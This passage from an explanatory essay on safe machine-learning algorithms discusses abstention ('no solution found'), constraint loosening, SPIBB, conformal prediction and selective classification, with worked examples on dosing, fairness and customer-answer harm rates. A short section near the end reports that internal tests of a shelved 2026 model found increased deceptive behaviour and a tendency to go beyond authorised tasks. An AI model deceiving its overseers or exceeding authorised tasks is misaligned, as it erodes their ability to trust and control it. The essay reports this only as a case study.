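| β | Loosening | New limit on the gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
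| 1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Choosing β has the same drawback as choosing a penalty weight, because an employer who picks β = 10 can't tell beforehand that the limit will become 0.17. With a linear cost, h(u) = γu, the method is equivalent to a penalty of fixed weight γ whenever the solution is at or over the original limit. A curved cost adapts better, since it adds almost nothing for a small loosening and more for each further step. If the user has several requirements, the algorithm relaxes furthest the ones that most worsen the main objective.

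The method also works when no solution meets the original limit. Hounie and colleagues prove that the balance between gain and cost exists under mild conditions. One of these is that P is convex, meaning each further step of loosening gains no more than the one before. However, their statistical guarantee bounds only the error in the optimal value of P(u) + h(u), not how far the returned model can exceed the original limit, or even the loosened one.

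They also found experimental support for the claim that limits chosen in advance can be too strict. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits to handle several kinds of transformation, with the same limit for each. On digits shifted sideways or vertically, accuracy was 94.6% with ordinary training, 93.7% with the strict constraints and 95.2% with the resilient method. The resilient method was also the most accurate of the three on the other four versions of the data.

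A second experiment shows that loosening a limit can leave some clients worse off. In federated learning, many clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. Hounie and colleagues required that no client's loss be much higher than the average, and compared the resilient method, which can loosen this limit, with one that kept it fixed. They ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared those at the same rank. In four settings, the resilient method was more accurate at 77% to 94% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 percentage points. At the remaining ranks it was less accurate, by up to 23.3 points.

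The algorithm loosened the limit most for clients with many examples from the rarer classes, the clients an equal-performance requirement is supposed to protect. Fixed limits did not fully protect them either, because some clients exceeded the limit by more on new data under the strict method. But a near-miss means something different here than it does for the digits, because loosening the limit helped some clients and hurt others. For the digits, the requirement was a way to improve accuracy, so loosening it sacrificed nothing the designer cared about.

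### The grade predictions

Thomas and colleagues compared penalties with a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students. They used nine entrance-exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. They required the mean prediction errors for women and men to differ by at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. For each student, they trained every method on all the other students. A negative gap in the table means the predictions were too low for women relative to men.

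| Method | Gap in mean errors |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Penalty, λ = 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian with penalty, λ = 1.0 | 0.00 |

The weight of 0.1 had almost no effect, and the safety-tested version with that weight stayed within the limit. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms had slightly higher mean squared errors than the standard methods, and they returned a solution in all 43,303 rounds.

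That last number shows that this data set was large enough, but not how often the algorithm would abstain on others. Any two training sets differed by a single student, so the rounds were close to one experiment repeated 43,303 times.

Setting the penalty λ to 1.0 also kept the average gap within the limit. Thomas and colleagues object that, judging by the error bars, the gap would exceed 0.05 more than 5% of the time, but near-identical training sets are weak evidence for that too. Their better argument is that a user would not have known to choose 1.0 over 0.1. A user could find out by measuring the gap on held-out data and rejecting the model with λ = 0.1, but allowing a model to be rejected after a test reintroduces abstention without a stated error rate.

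### The reply and the negligence standard

Thomas and colleagues reply that having too little data does not oblige anyone to use a method without guarantees. This is a good answer to someone who would drop the requirement altogether, but a weaker one to Chamon and Ribeiro, who offer a looser guarantee. It does not help a user who has no baseline and must decide today.

The negligence standard is a compromise for such users. The algorithm abstains only if a *lower* confidence bound on g is above 0. δ then limits the chance of blocking an acceptable solution, whereas under a behavioural constraint it limits the chance of returning an unacceptable one.

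The difference is large when there is little data. In the customer-question example, with its 10% limit, 100 test cases and Hoeffding's inequality, a model's true harm rate has to reach about 30% before the negligence rule blocks it 95% of the time. With 1,000 cases, it has to reach about 16%. Unlike a penalty alone, the rule stops gross violations, but it also gives developers a reason to collect less data, because a small sample rarely provides enough evidence to block their models. Violations are even harder to prove if the algorithm chose its solution using the same data, since the solution will tend to look better on those data than it really is.

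### When loosening amounts to asking again

Suppose an employer would respond to NSF by raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 and running the algorithm again. If the employer states this in advance, an algorithm that loosens the limit automatically only saves the employer from rerunning it. The cost function h can serve as that advance instruction, because it specifies how much accuracy the employer would require in return for each further loosening. Automatic loosening is equivalent to rerunning the algorithm only if the algorithm reports the new limit and tests the solution against it as strictly as it would have against the old one.

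Resilient learning meets the first condition, since it computes a loosening for every requirement, but not the second. A designer could add the missing test by choosing θ and u on the first part of the data and then checking on the rest that an upper confidence bound on g(θ) − u is at most 0. If the check fails, the algorithm returns NSF. Since θ and u are fixed before the algorithm uses the test data, the probability of returning a solution that breaks the loosened limit is at most δ. But this guarantee is of little use if u is large, so the user should also set a maximum for u.

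Loosening a limit hides a failure when the person relying on the solution cannot see that the limit has moved. A penalty method returns the same kind of model whether the violation is zero or large. An employer who receives only the model and is told it was trained with a fairness penalty may well assume that it is fair. In the federated experiment, each client can compute how much its own limit was loosened, so a hospital could discover that the algorithm had relaxed the limit that protected it. But the designer chose the cost function, and the method gives the hospital no way to refuse the looser limit.

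An algorithm that loosens the user's limits can tell the user more than NSF does if it reports how far it loosened them. Suppose the employer demands that the prediction gap and the error gap both stay within 0.1, which is impossible because the two must add up to at least 2. A Seldonian algorithm returns NSF, and the employer cannot tell whether the demands conflict or there were too few data. With plenty of data and a high, equal quadratic penalty for loosening either demand, the resilient method loosens each limit by about 0.9, to roughly ten times what the employer asked for. The employer can see from those two numbers, but not from the fitted line alone, that the demands are far out of reach.

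## The case for holding back only where the data are thin

A dosing rule is a collection of decisions about different kinds of patient, and a clinic may have hundreds of records for one kind and a handful for another. Abstaining outright and loosening the requirement both treat such a solution as a single unit. If the algorithm rejects the whole rule because of the rare patients, the common ones miss an improvement that the records support. Some researchers therefore want the algorithm to depart from the baseline only where data are plentiful.

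### Copying the baseline

A leading method of this kind is safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) describe in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. It applies to reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as each dose for each kind of patient. The algorithm receives the baseline policy and a fixed set of records of what happened under it. It then takes four steps:

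1. It counts how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the records.
2. Where the count is below a threshold N, it copies the baseline's probability of taking that action in that state.
3. In each state, it gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold.
4. It re-estimates the values, since a change in one state affects the value of actions that lead there, and repeats step 3 until the policy stops changing.

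Suppose a clinic has treated 500 typical patients and 30 with kidney disease. Each patient gets one dose, so the estimated value of a dose is its success rate. With a threshold of 20 records, the rules compare as follows.

| Patients | Dose | Successes | Doctors now | Highest success rate | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Low | 30 of 50 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Typical | Standard | 280 of 400 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
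| Typical | High | 40 of 50 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kidney disease | Low | 3 of 3 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Kidney disease | Standard | 17 of 24 | 80% | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Kidney disease | High | 2 of 3 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

An algorithm that picks the dose with the highest observed success rate would switch every kidney patient to the low dose based on three records. SPIBB keeps the doctors' usual mix of doses for kidney patients and still moves typical patients to the high dose. In effect, it returns "no solution found" only for the kidney patients.

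The last column shows a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. In the first preprint of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche and Trichelair (2017) justify such a variant by noting that the actions a good baseline seldom takes are often bad ones or deliberate experiments, which strict copying repeats. The variant did better than strict copying in most of the later experiments, but it has no proof of safety.

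A Seldonian algorithm could also return the mixed rule if Θ contains it and the algorithm picks it as the candidate. SPIBB instead restricts the search in advance to policies that follow the baseline where records are few. It has no separate safety test, so its guarantee must cover every policy the search might choose.

### What the guarantee is worth

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

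ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √(2 ln(2SA·2^S/δ)/N) − estimated gain.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ, below 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The estimated gain is the improvement over the baseline in a model built from the records. Like Chamon and Ribeiro's tolerance τ, ζ allows a small violation.

Laroche and colleagues ran their main test on a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, where γ is 0.95 and the total reward is at most 1. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 20, the first term of ζ is 128. The baseline scores 0.4 and no policy can score below 0, so the formula rules out nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million records for each state-action pair, and the algorithm would then copy the baseline everywhere with any realistic data set. The thresholds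 that work in practice are far below those required for a useful guarantee.

They do work well, though. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times and measured both the average score and the mean of the worst 1% of runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very poor, sometimes even with large data sets. This happened because the baseline takes some actions so rarely that thousands of records contain only one or two examples of them. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, except that they fell slightly below it when SPIBB used a low threshold on only ten recorded attempts.

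The comparison included High Confidence Policy Improvement, the 2015 method that tests a whole policy and rejects it if it fails. This method was nearly safe but improved on the baseline less than SPIBB did, even at its best setting, δ = 0.9, which is hardly a safety requirement. Two other methods included whole-policy safety tests, but their policies failed every time, so the researchers reported scores for policies that a cautious user would never have received. This is good evidence that whole-policy tests can waste usable data, at least when the state space is small enough to count.

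SPIBB's advantage depends on how good the baseline policy is. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, SPIBB was the only safe method in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was strong. When the baseline was weak, ordinary learning was safer and performed better on average, because almost any change was an improvement and SPIBB kept a bad policy for too long.

Larger problems have no exact counts, since the same state may never occur twice. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues instead counted records of similar states, using the distance between them, and trained a neural network. Without the restriction, the network did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB beat the baseline on both measures. The proof does not cover this version, which also relies on the designer's judgment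 of which states are similar.

SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities to copy them, and no clinic has a formula for how its doctors choose. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) estimate the probabilities from how often each action appears in the records. They prove that this adds an error that shrinks as the records accumulate, and in their experiments using the estimates reduced performance only slightly.

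### A softer threshold

A hard threshold treats 19 records as worthless and 20 as sufficient. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget for change in each state:

Σ over a of e(s, a)·|π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here π is the new policy, π_b is the baseline and e(s, a) is the uncertainty about taking action a in state s, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the data record a in s. Moving probability between well-recorded actions uses little of the budget. With their uncertainty formula, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the clinic could move up to 32 percentage points from the standard to the high dose for typical patients, but only 8 for kidney patients.

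In the random problems, this version did better than SPIBB on average and in the worst runs. Nadjahi and colleagues also claimed it was provably safe. Their proof assumes that the uncertainty about the next decision is, on average, less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one.

In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail in very simple cases. Suppose one state leads to n others with equal probability. Each successor then has about one n-th of the first state's records, so the average uncertainty at the next step is at least √n times as large. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of at most 1.05, but two successors give a factor of at least 1.41. In the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 in which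 the assumption held throughout.

The repaired algorithm adds a condition. In every state, the new policy must put its probability on actions that, on average, did at least as well in the records as the baseline's mix. If the recorded returns are independent, the loss relative to the baseline is then at most εG/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G is the largest possible return. In 10,000 trials on each of two benchmarks, the repaired version performed almost as well as the original. Another new version performed best in the family, but it has no proof.

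Even the repaired version had no effective guarantee in those trials, because the researchers tuned it for performance and arrived at δ = 1, where the guaranteed probability of safety is only "at least zero". *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022), an extended version of the work, tested settings that give meaningful bounds and concluded that these need "huge amounts of data". In the 25-square grid, for example, the formula requires about 2.7 million records of each of two equally common actions to limit the loss to 0.1 while allowing a full switch between them.

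### Handing the decision back

Where data are scarce, an algorithm can leave the decision to the doctor instead of imitating the doctor. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that does this, Decision Points RL. In each state, it keeps only the actions that occur at least N times in the records and whose average result is at least as good as the average for that state. If no action qualifies, it outputs DEFER. Otherwise, it chooses among the qualifying actions, taking into account the states they lead to.

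In the clinic, the algorithm would recommend the high dose for typical patients. For kidney patients, only the standard dose has enough records, and its success rate of 71% is below the group's average of 73%, so the algorithm would defer. It does not need the doctors' probabilities. Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB's worst runs became considerably worse when it had to estimate the baseline's probabilities, a less encouraging result than that of Simão and colleagues. How much this estimation hurts performance probably depends on the problem.

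The guarantee is also tighter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

V/(1 − γ) · √(ln(C/δ)/N),

where C is the number of pairs that occur at least N times. Rarely visited states add nothing to C, so the bound does not get worse as the list of possible states grows. In the 25-square grid, a loss of at most 0.1 would require a threshold of about 300,000. That is around a hundredth of SPIBB's figure, though still out of reach for a clinic.

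Sharma and colleagues first tested Decision Points RL on a 10-by-10 grid with a "careless" expert who acts perfectly except in a few states, where the expert usually picks the worst move. The algorithm matched the other methods on average and was safer in its worst runs. This case suits it best because a few frequent mistakes leave plenty of records in the states that need correcting.

The next test used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Here the algorithm counts similar patients, and its guarantee has an extra term for how much the value of a treatment may differ between them. With a threshold of 50, it deferred in more than 95% of cases and was the only method whose estimated results were better than the doctors'. The estimate comes from old records, not from treating patients under the new policy, so it is weaker evidence than the simulations. But a physician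 could realistically review a short list of proposed changes, which an algorithm that had to return a complete policy or nothing could not have offered.

### Declining a single input

Per-input abstention is older than any of these methods. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, derived the best rule for a classifier that may reject an input. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a rejection cost c and a right answer nothing. If the most likely label has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should reject the input whenever

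p < 1 − c.

With c = 0.1, the model answers only when it assigns its answer a probability of at least 90%. This rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but a trained model only estimates them, and it can assign 95% to an answer even when its training data contained almost no similar inputs.

Selective classification therefore measures the results directly, using coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose the model that answers customers' questions gives 120 harmful answers in 1,000 test cases. It fails a safety test with a limit of 10%, because Hoeffding's bound on its rate of harmful answers is 15.9%. If it instead declines the 20% of questions it is least confident about, and 40 of its other 800 answers are harmful, the selective risk in the sample is 5% and the bound is 9.3%. The model then passes with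 80% coverage, although the declined questions may come mostly from one group of customers.

This limits the share of harmful answers *among those the model gives*, whereas δ cannot limit the share of bad solutions among those an algorithm returns. The user can check a sample of the model's many answers, but an algorithm returns only one solution from one data set, so the user cannot observe how often its returned solutions are bad.

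Li, Littman and Walsh set a stricter standard in 2008, which they called "knows what it knows" learning. For each input, the learner must either give a prediction within a set distance of the truth or abstain, in which case it observes the outcome. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of its predictions must be accurate, and the number of abstentions must stay below a limit that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For example, if each of 50 possible inputs has a fixed answer, a learner that memorises outcomes abstains at most 50 times.

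Laroche and colleagues say this idea inspired SPIBB, but their algorithm learns from a fixed set of records. It gains no new observation when it declines, so the gap remains until someone collects more data. Deferring to the doctor does not fill the gap either if the doctor keeps giving kidney patients the standard dose.

### Answering with every label

Conformal prediction seems to avoid abstention altogether. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 95%. The user sets aside n calibration cases and gives each a score for how badly its true label fits the model's prediction. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

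k = (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up.

For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. The guarantee holds because the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank if the case comes from the same source as the others.

With 19 calibration cases, k is 19 and the threshold is the highest score. With 18, k is also 19, but there is no nineteenth score. The method then has to include every label, because a new case's score would exceed all 18 with probability 1 in 19, or 5.3%, which is more than the permitted 5%. So with fewer than 19 cases, a classifier that separates healthy people from cancer patients returns "healthy or cancer" for everyone.

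The full set is another form of "no solution found" (NSF). Both satisfy the requirement whatever the data, give the user no information, and appear when there is too little evidence to exclude anything.

The Neyman-Pearson algorithm of Tong and colleagues also takes its threshold from sorted scores, but it needs 59 cases rather than 19 because its guarantee is stronger. The conformal guarantee limits the error rate only on average over possible calibration sets and new cases. With 19 calibration cases, there is a 38% chance (0.95^19) that the conformal method's true error rate is above 5%. The Neyman-Pearson algorithm keeps that chance below 5%.

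The 95% is also an average over inputs. If one patient in ten has kidney disease, and the sets contain the true label for all typical patients but only half of the kidney patients, the overall figure is still 95%. To protect the kidney patients, the clinic would have to calibrate on them separately. With fewer than 19 of them, the method would return every label again.

### Requirements that do not divide

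Local abstention suits requirements about each decision, or about an average that every good decision improves. It can fail when the requirement limits the gap between groups. In the clinic's records, the success rate is 70% for typical patients and 73% for those with kidney disease. SPIBB raises the first to an estimated 80% and leaves the second unchanged, so the gap grows from 3 points to 7. If the clinic required the gap to stay within 5 points, the original rule would meet the limit and the new one would break it, even though neither group is worse off. No single dose causes the violation, so the clinic can detect it only by testing the complete rule.

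Copying the baseline also helps only if the baseline is acceptable. If the clinic required a 75% success rate in every group, leaving the kidney patients with their doctors' usual mix would leave that requirement unmet. SPIBB's guarantee would still hold, because it requires only that the new policy not be much worse than the old one.

Finally, someone has to choose the threshold below which data count as thin. Laroche et al. and Scholl et al. tried many settings in simulators that could measure how well each resulting policy performed. A clinic has no such simulator. If it tries several thresholds on its own records and keeps the one that looks best, it makes the same mistake as an algorithm that tests many candidates on the same data.

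In the customer-question example, the 9.3% bound is valid only if the developers chose the cut-off for declining without looking at the test cases. If they compared 20 cut-offs on those cases, the simplest correction is to divide δ by 20, although procedures such as Learn then Test can be less conservative. Dividing δ by 20 raises the bound for the same 800 answers to 11.1%, and the model fails. If the other cut-offs fail too, the only option the developers can certify from these data is declining every question, which amounts to returning NSF.

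## Whether abstaining is itself safe

If a company's model declines every question, its customers may turn to an older model or to staff, or go without answers, and any of these could do harm. A Seldonian algorithm's guarantee does not cover that harm, because its designers count returning "no solution found" (NSF) as safe by definition, setting g(NSF) ≤ 0. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues write that this definition suits problems where returning NSF does not itself cause bad behaviour. They think this is usually true when the algorithm is only meant to improve on a solution already in use.

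### Requirements relative to the baseline

Defining abstention as safe is easiest to defend when the requirement is that a new solution be no worse than the baseline. The insulin requirement takes this form because no treatment can rule out low blood sugar entirely. If the algorithm abstains, the patient stays on the current rule, which is the baseline, so the requirement is met.

In UMass' *Advanced Topics*, part of the tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, the user labels each outcome 1 if it is undesirable and 0 if it is not. For every test case, the algorithm takes the label under the new solution and subtracts the label under the current one, θ_cur. The average of these differences estimates

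g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − Pr(U | θ_cur),

where U is the event that an undesirable outcome occurs. If θ is the current solution, g is exactly 0 for every data distribution. The user doesn't need to know how often the current solution does harm.

Abstaining keeps the baseline, which is safe by definition, but a safety test might not confirm this. The difference between a candidate and the baseline on each case ranges from −1 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points for 1,000 cases. A test with that margin would reject the baseline if someone entered it as a candidate, even though every difference would be zero.

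The 2015 method, high-confidence policy improvement, instead compares a lower confidence bound on a policy's performance with a fixed floor, ρ₋. Thomas and colleagues suggest setting ρ₋ to an estimate of the performance of the policy already in use, to persuade a user to let an algorithm adjust that policy.

Their repeated version, Daedalus, keeps a list of policies treated as safe, which at first contains only the initial policy. Each round, it collects new data with the listed policy that has the highest predicted performance, then tests a new candidate. If the candidate passes and looks better than the others, it joins the list. If the algorithm returns NSF, Daedalus falls back on the policies already listed. In one simulation, the version with the strictest bound never changed the policy when it had only 50 recorded runs, so performance stayed at the initial policy's level. Across all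 the experiments, Daedalus wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

Falling back on the existing policy meets the safety requirement only if the floor is no higher than that policy's performance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives an example in which a policy chooses advertisements for visitors to a website. Visitors clicked on 0.432% of the advertisements chosen by the existing policy, and the 95% lower bound on the click rate for a new policy was 0.447%. With a floor of 0.432%, the new policy passes. With a floor of 0.45%, the algorithm would return "no solution found", and the company would keep using the existing policy even though it is below the floor.

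Even a floor set at the baseline's own performance can be slightly wrong, because that performance is estimated. If the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the baseline falls below the floor about half the time. With plenty of data the shortfall is small and few users would mind it, but the fallback is no longer guaranteed to meet the requirement.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, avoid this by never estimating the baseline separately. They look for the policy π that achieves

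max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)].

Here π_B is the baseline policy, ρ is the expected total reward, and ξ is any model of the environment consistent with the data. The baseline scores 0 in this formula, so the best policy scores at least 0. That policy is therefore no worse than the baseline if the true model is among those considered. The algorithm doesn't need to return NSF because it can return the baseline instead.

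More common methods test whether the new policy's worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case. Petrik and colleagues show the difference with an example in which the data leave two possibilities open.

| Policy | Reward if A is true | Reward if B is true | Smallest gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First option | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second option | 2 | 2 | 0 |
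| Even mix of the two options | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The even mix beats the baseline by half a point under both possibilities, but it fails the common test because its worst case of 1.5 is below the baseline's best case of 2. Only the second option passes, and it doesn't guarantee a gain. The baseline also fails, so a user who abstains after a failed test may return to a policy that the same test would reject.

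Like SPIBB, the method of Petrik and colleagues can keep the baseline in only some states. But finding the exact answer is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. Their practical version assumes the model of the baseline's actions has no errors, so its guarantee depends on having many records of those actions.

### What an abstention should count as

The UMass tutorial also describes a fixed limit, which replaces the current solution's label with a constant p chosen by the user. A new solution must then cause undesirable outcomes no more than a fraction p of the time. The current solution may exceed that limit, and if it does, g(NSF) ≤ 0 is false as a description of what happens after the algorithm abstains.

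A simple correction is to give NSF the g of whatever happens next. Let F be the fallback, such as an older model, a doctor's judgement or doing nothing. Then

g(NSF) = g(F).

If g(F) is at most 0, the usual definition holds and nothing changes. If g(F) is above 0, every abstention counts as a failure, so the algorithm must return an acceptable solution with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm that always returns NSF then fails on every data set, so it can no longer serve as proof that a Seldonian algorithm always exists.

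If abstaining is unsafe, a safe algorithm may still exist when the data are good enough, as in the coin example after about 270 tosses. No safe algorithm exists after only 10 tosses, or when the request is impossible.

The user rarely knows g(F) but can often estimate it. Suppose a company limits harmful answers to 10% and reviews 1,000 answers from its current model. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, the company can conclude that the model meets the limit if at most 61 answers are harmful, and that it does not if 139 or more are. If the count is between 62 and 138, the review is inconclusive and doesn't justify assuming g(NSF) ≤ 0.

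### Cases with no safe default

Sometimes there is no earlier solution to return to. Suppose a city opens an emergency phone line and wants a model to rank the calls, on condition that at most 5% of urgent callers wait more than ten minutes. If the algorithm abstains, the operators will still take the calls in some order, probably the order of arrival. The city should treat that order as a solution and estimate its g. If 12% of urgent callers would wait more than ten minutes, g(NSF) is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07.

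A company considering its first chatbot is in a better position because it can decide not to launch one. A chatbot that nobody uses gives no harmful answers, so g(NSF) is −0.10 if the limit on harmful answers is 10%. Customers may miss out on something useful, which lowers f but doesn't violate the requirement.

Abstaining is harder to defend as safe when someone has to decide anyway, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable in that case. The problem is worst if the algorithm abstained because the request was impossible. For example, the employer who wants both the prediction gap and the error gap to stay within 0.1 cannot have both, because the groups' outcomes differ by 2. A manager who predicts the applicants' aptitudes instead must also break at least one of the demands, for the same reason. Returning NSF then amounts to using the manager's predictions,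 and its g is above 0 if the employer combines the demands into one constraint. The employer could draw lots instead of making predictions, but would then need a different requirement.

The baseline may also be the reason the user wanted a new solution. Suppose the limit is 10% and the company's current model gives harmful answers to 13% of questions, so g(NSF) is 0.03. A candidate with a true rate of 11% also exceeds the limit, so the algorithm should reject it, which leaves customers with the more harmful current model.

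The company could require only that a new model be no worse than the current one. Abstaining would then be acceptable, but only because the company has given up its limit, and a model with a 13% harm rate could stay in service indefinitely. The comparison can also take a lot of data. With Hoeffding's inequality, a model with an observed improvement of two percentage points needs about 15,000 test cases to pass. A more sensible rule might accept any model that meets the limit or does less harm than the current one, but still record g(NSF) as 0.03 so that the company knows an abstention leaves it with a problem to fix. The company might also choose another fallback, such as sending the questions to staff, and measure their harm rate instead.

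A baseline that once met the requirement can stop meeting it. Suppose a bank allows its fraud filter to miss at most 5% of frauds. The filter missed 3% when the bank adopted it, but it now misses 8% because criminals have changed their methods. In their 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if conditions change. They add that companies commonly retrain advertising policies daily for this reason.

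The bank should therefore estimate g(NSF) from recent cases, although it may not have the 59 recent frauds needed to certify a 5% limit. A relative requirement, that a filter be no worse than the old one, is easier to meet. The old filter meets it automatically, even if it now fails to protect customers' money. Drift doesn't make it safer to return a new filter, because the algorithm may have trained and tested that filter on outdated cases too.

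Waiting can do harm even if the baseline has not changed. Suppose a clinic's current dosing rule causes 40 dangerous episodes a month and a better rule would cause 30. If the clinic requires only that a new rule be no worse than the current one, it may abstain for as long as it likes, although each month costs ten episodes. To make the delay count, the clinic could limit the total to 200 episodes over six months. If it adopts the better rule after w months,

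g(NSF) = 40w + 30(6 − w) − 200 = 10w − 20.

Abstaining is then acceptable if the wait lasts no more than two months. The clinic can't know how long it will take to collect enough data, or whether it will find a better rule. A cautious clinic would assume it will keep the current rule for all six months, which makes g(NSF) equal to 40.

### Who bears the abstentions

A fallback that is acceptable on average may still serve some people worse than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this for abstention on individual inputs in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained ordinary classifiers on five data sets in which a misleading clue usually points to the right label, then let the classifiers abstain on the inputs they were least confident about. Average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but accuracy for the group where it was lowest often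 rose little or even fell.

One task was to judge how two sentences were logically related. When the classifier declined half of all inputs, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. In another task, identifying hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier declined more inputs.

The chest X-ray data show why this could matter in medicine. The task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated. Abstaining on uncertain X-rays sometimes raised the worst group's accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it.

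To check whether abstention favoured some groups, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the imaginary ones on the group with the lowest accuracy. They made many errors on that group with high confidence, and abstention removes only uncertain answers.

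A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Each answer's score is the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in the first group and −0.5 in the second. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, its accuracy on the inputs it still answers rises from 84% to 96% in the first group but falls from 31% to 18% in the second.

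But these percentages don't include what happens to the declined cases. If a doctor decides those cases with an error rate of 10%, the overall error rate falls from 16% to 7% in the first group and from 69% to 37% in the second. The second group's improvement comes entirely from the doctor, since the model's answers for that group become less reliable. If declined patients had to wait weeks for an appointment, a larger share of the second group would be delayed, because the model declines 62% of that group's cases and 48% of the first group's.

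Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. Their training method, group distributionally robust optimisation, requires a group label for each training example, and developers often don't have these labels.

### A model held back in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. The news reports do not compare the decision with NSF, and it came with no formal statistical guarantee, but it resembles abstaining with a baseline to return to, because earlier models stayed in service. OpenAI's list of releases also includes a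 cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September. The finding on deception only compared the new model with its predecessor, so it could not show that the predecessor was acceptable.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the fallback left a gap of nearly two months before the next Astra release, during a fierce contest with Anthropic for business customers. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that expects to fall behind its competitors whenever it uses the fallback has a reason to weaken the requirement instead.

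## How often learners abstain

The more often an algorithm abstains, the more its fallback matters. A poor baseline rarely does damage if the algorithm abstains on one data set in twenty, but if it abstains on nineteen in twenty, the user has in effect kept the baseline. For a single candidate, the abstention rate depends on how far inside the limit the candidate lies, how much the measurements vary and how many of them the safety test has.

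### The rate for a fixed candidate

Let m be the margin, −g(θ), and let σ be the standard deviation of one measurement of g. The average of n independent measurements has mean −m and standard deviation σ/√n, and for large n it is roughly normal. The t version of the safety test adds an allowance of about zσ/√n to this average, where z is the 1 − δ quantile of the normal distribution (1.645 for δ = 0.05). It abstains if the total is above 0, which happens when the average exceeds its own mean by more than m − zσ/√n. Dividing by σ/√n turns this distance into m√n/σ − z standard deviations, so

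Pr(NSF) ≈ Φ(z − m√n/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

In the customer-question example, the limit on harmful answers is 10%. A model with a true harm rate of 8% has m = 0.02 and σ = √(0.08 × 0.92), or 0.27. The abstention rate is 50% when m√n/σ equals z, which takes about 500 test cases. It falls to 5% when m√n/σ equals 2z, which takes about 2,000.

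With Hoeffding's inequality, the allowance depends on the range b of the measurements instead of σ, and the rate becomes

Pr(NSF) ≈ Φ((b√(ln(1/δ)/2) − m√n)/σ).

The table gives the number of test cases that each bound needs, with δ = 0.05.

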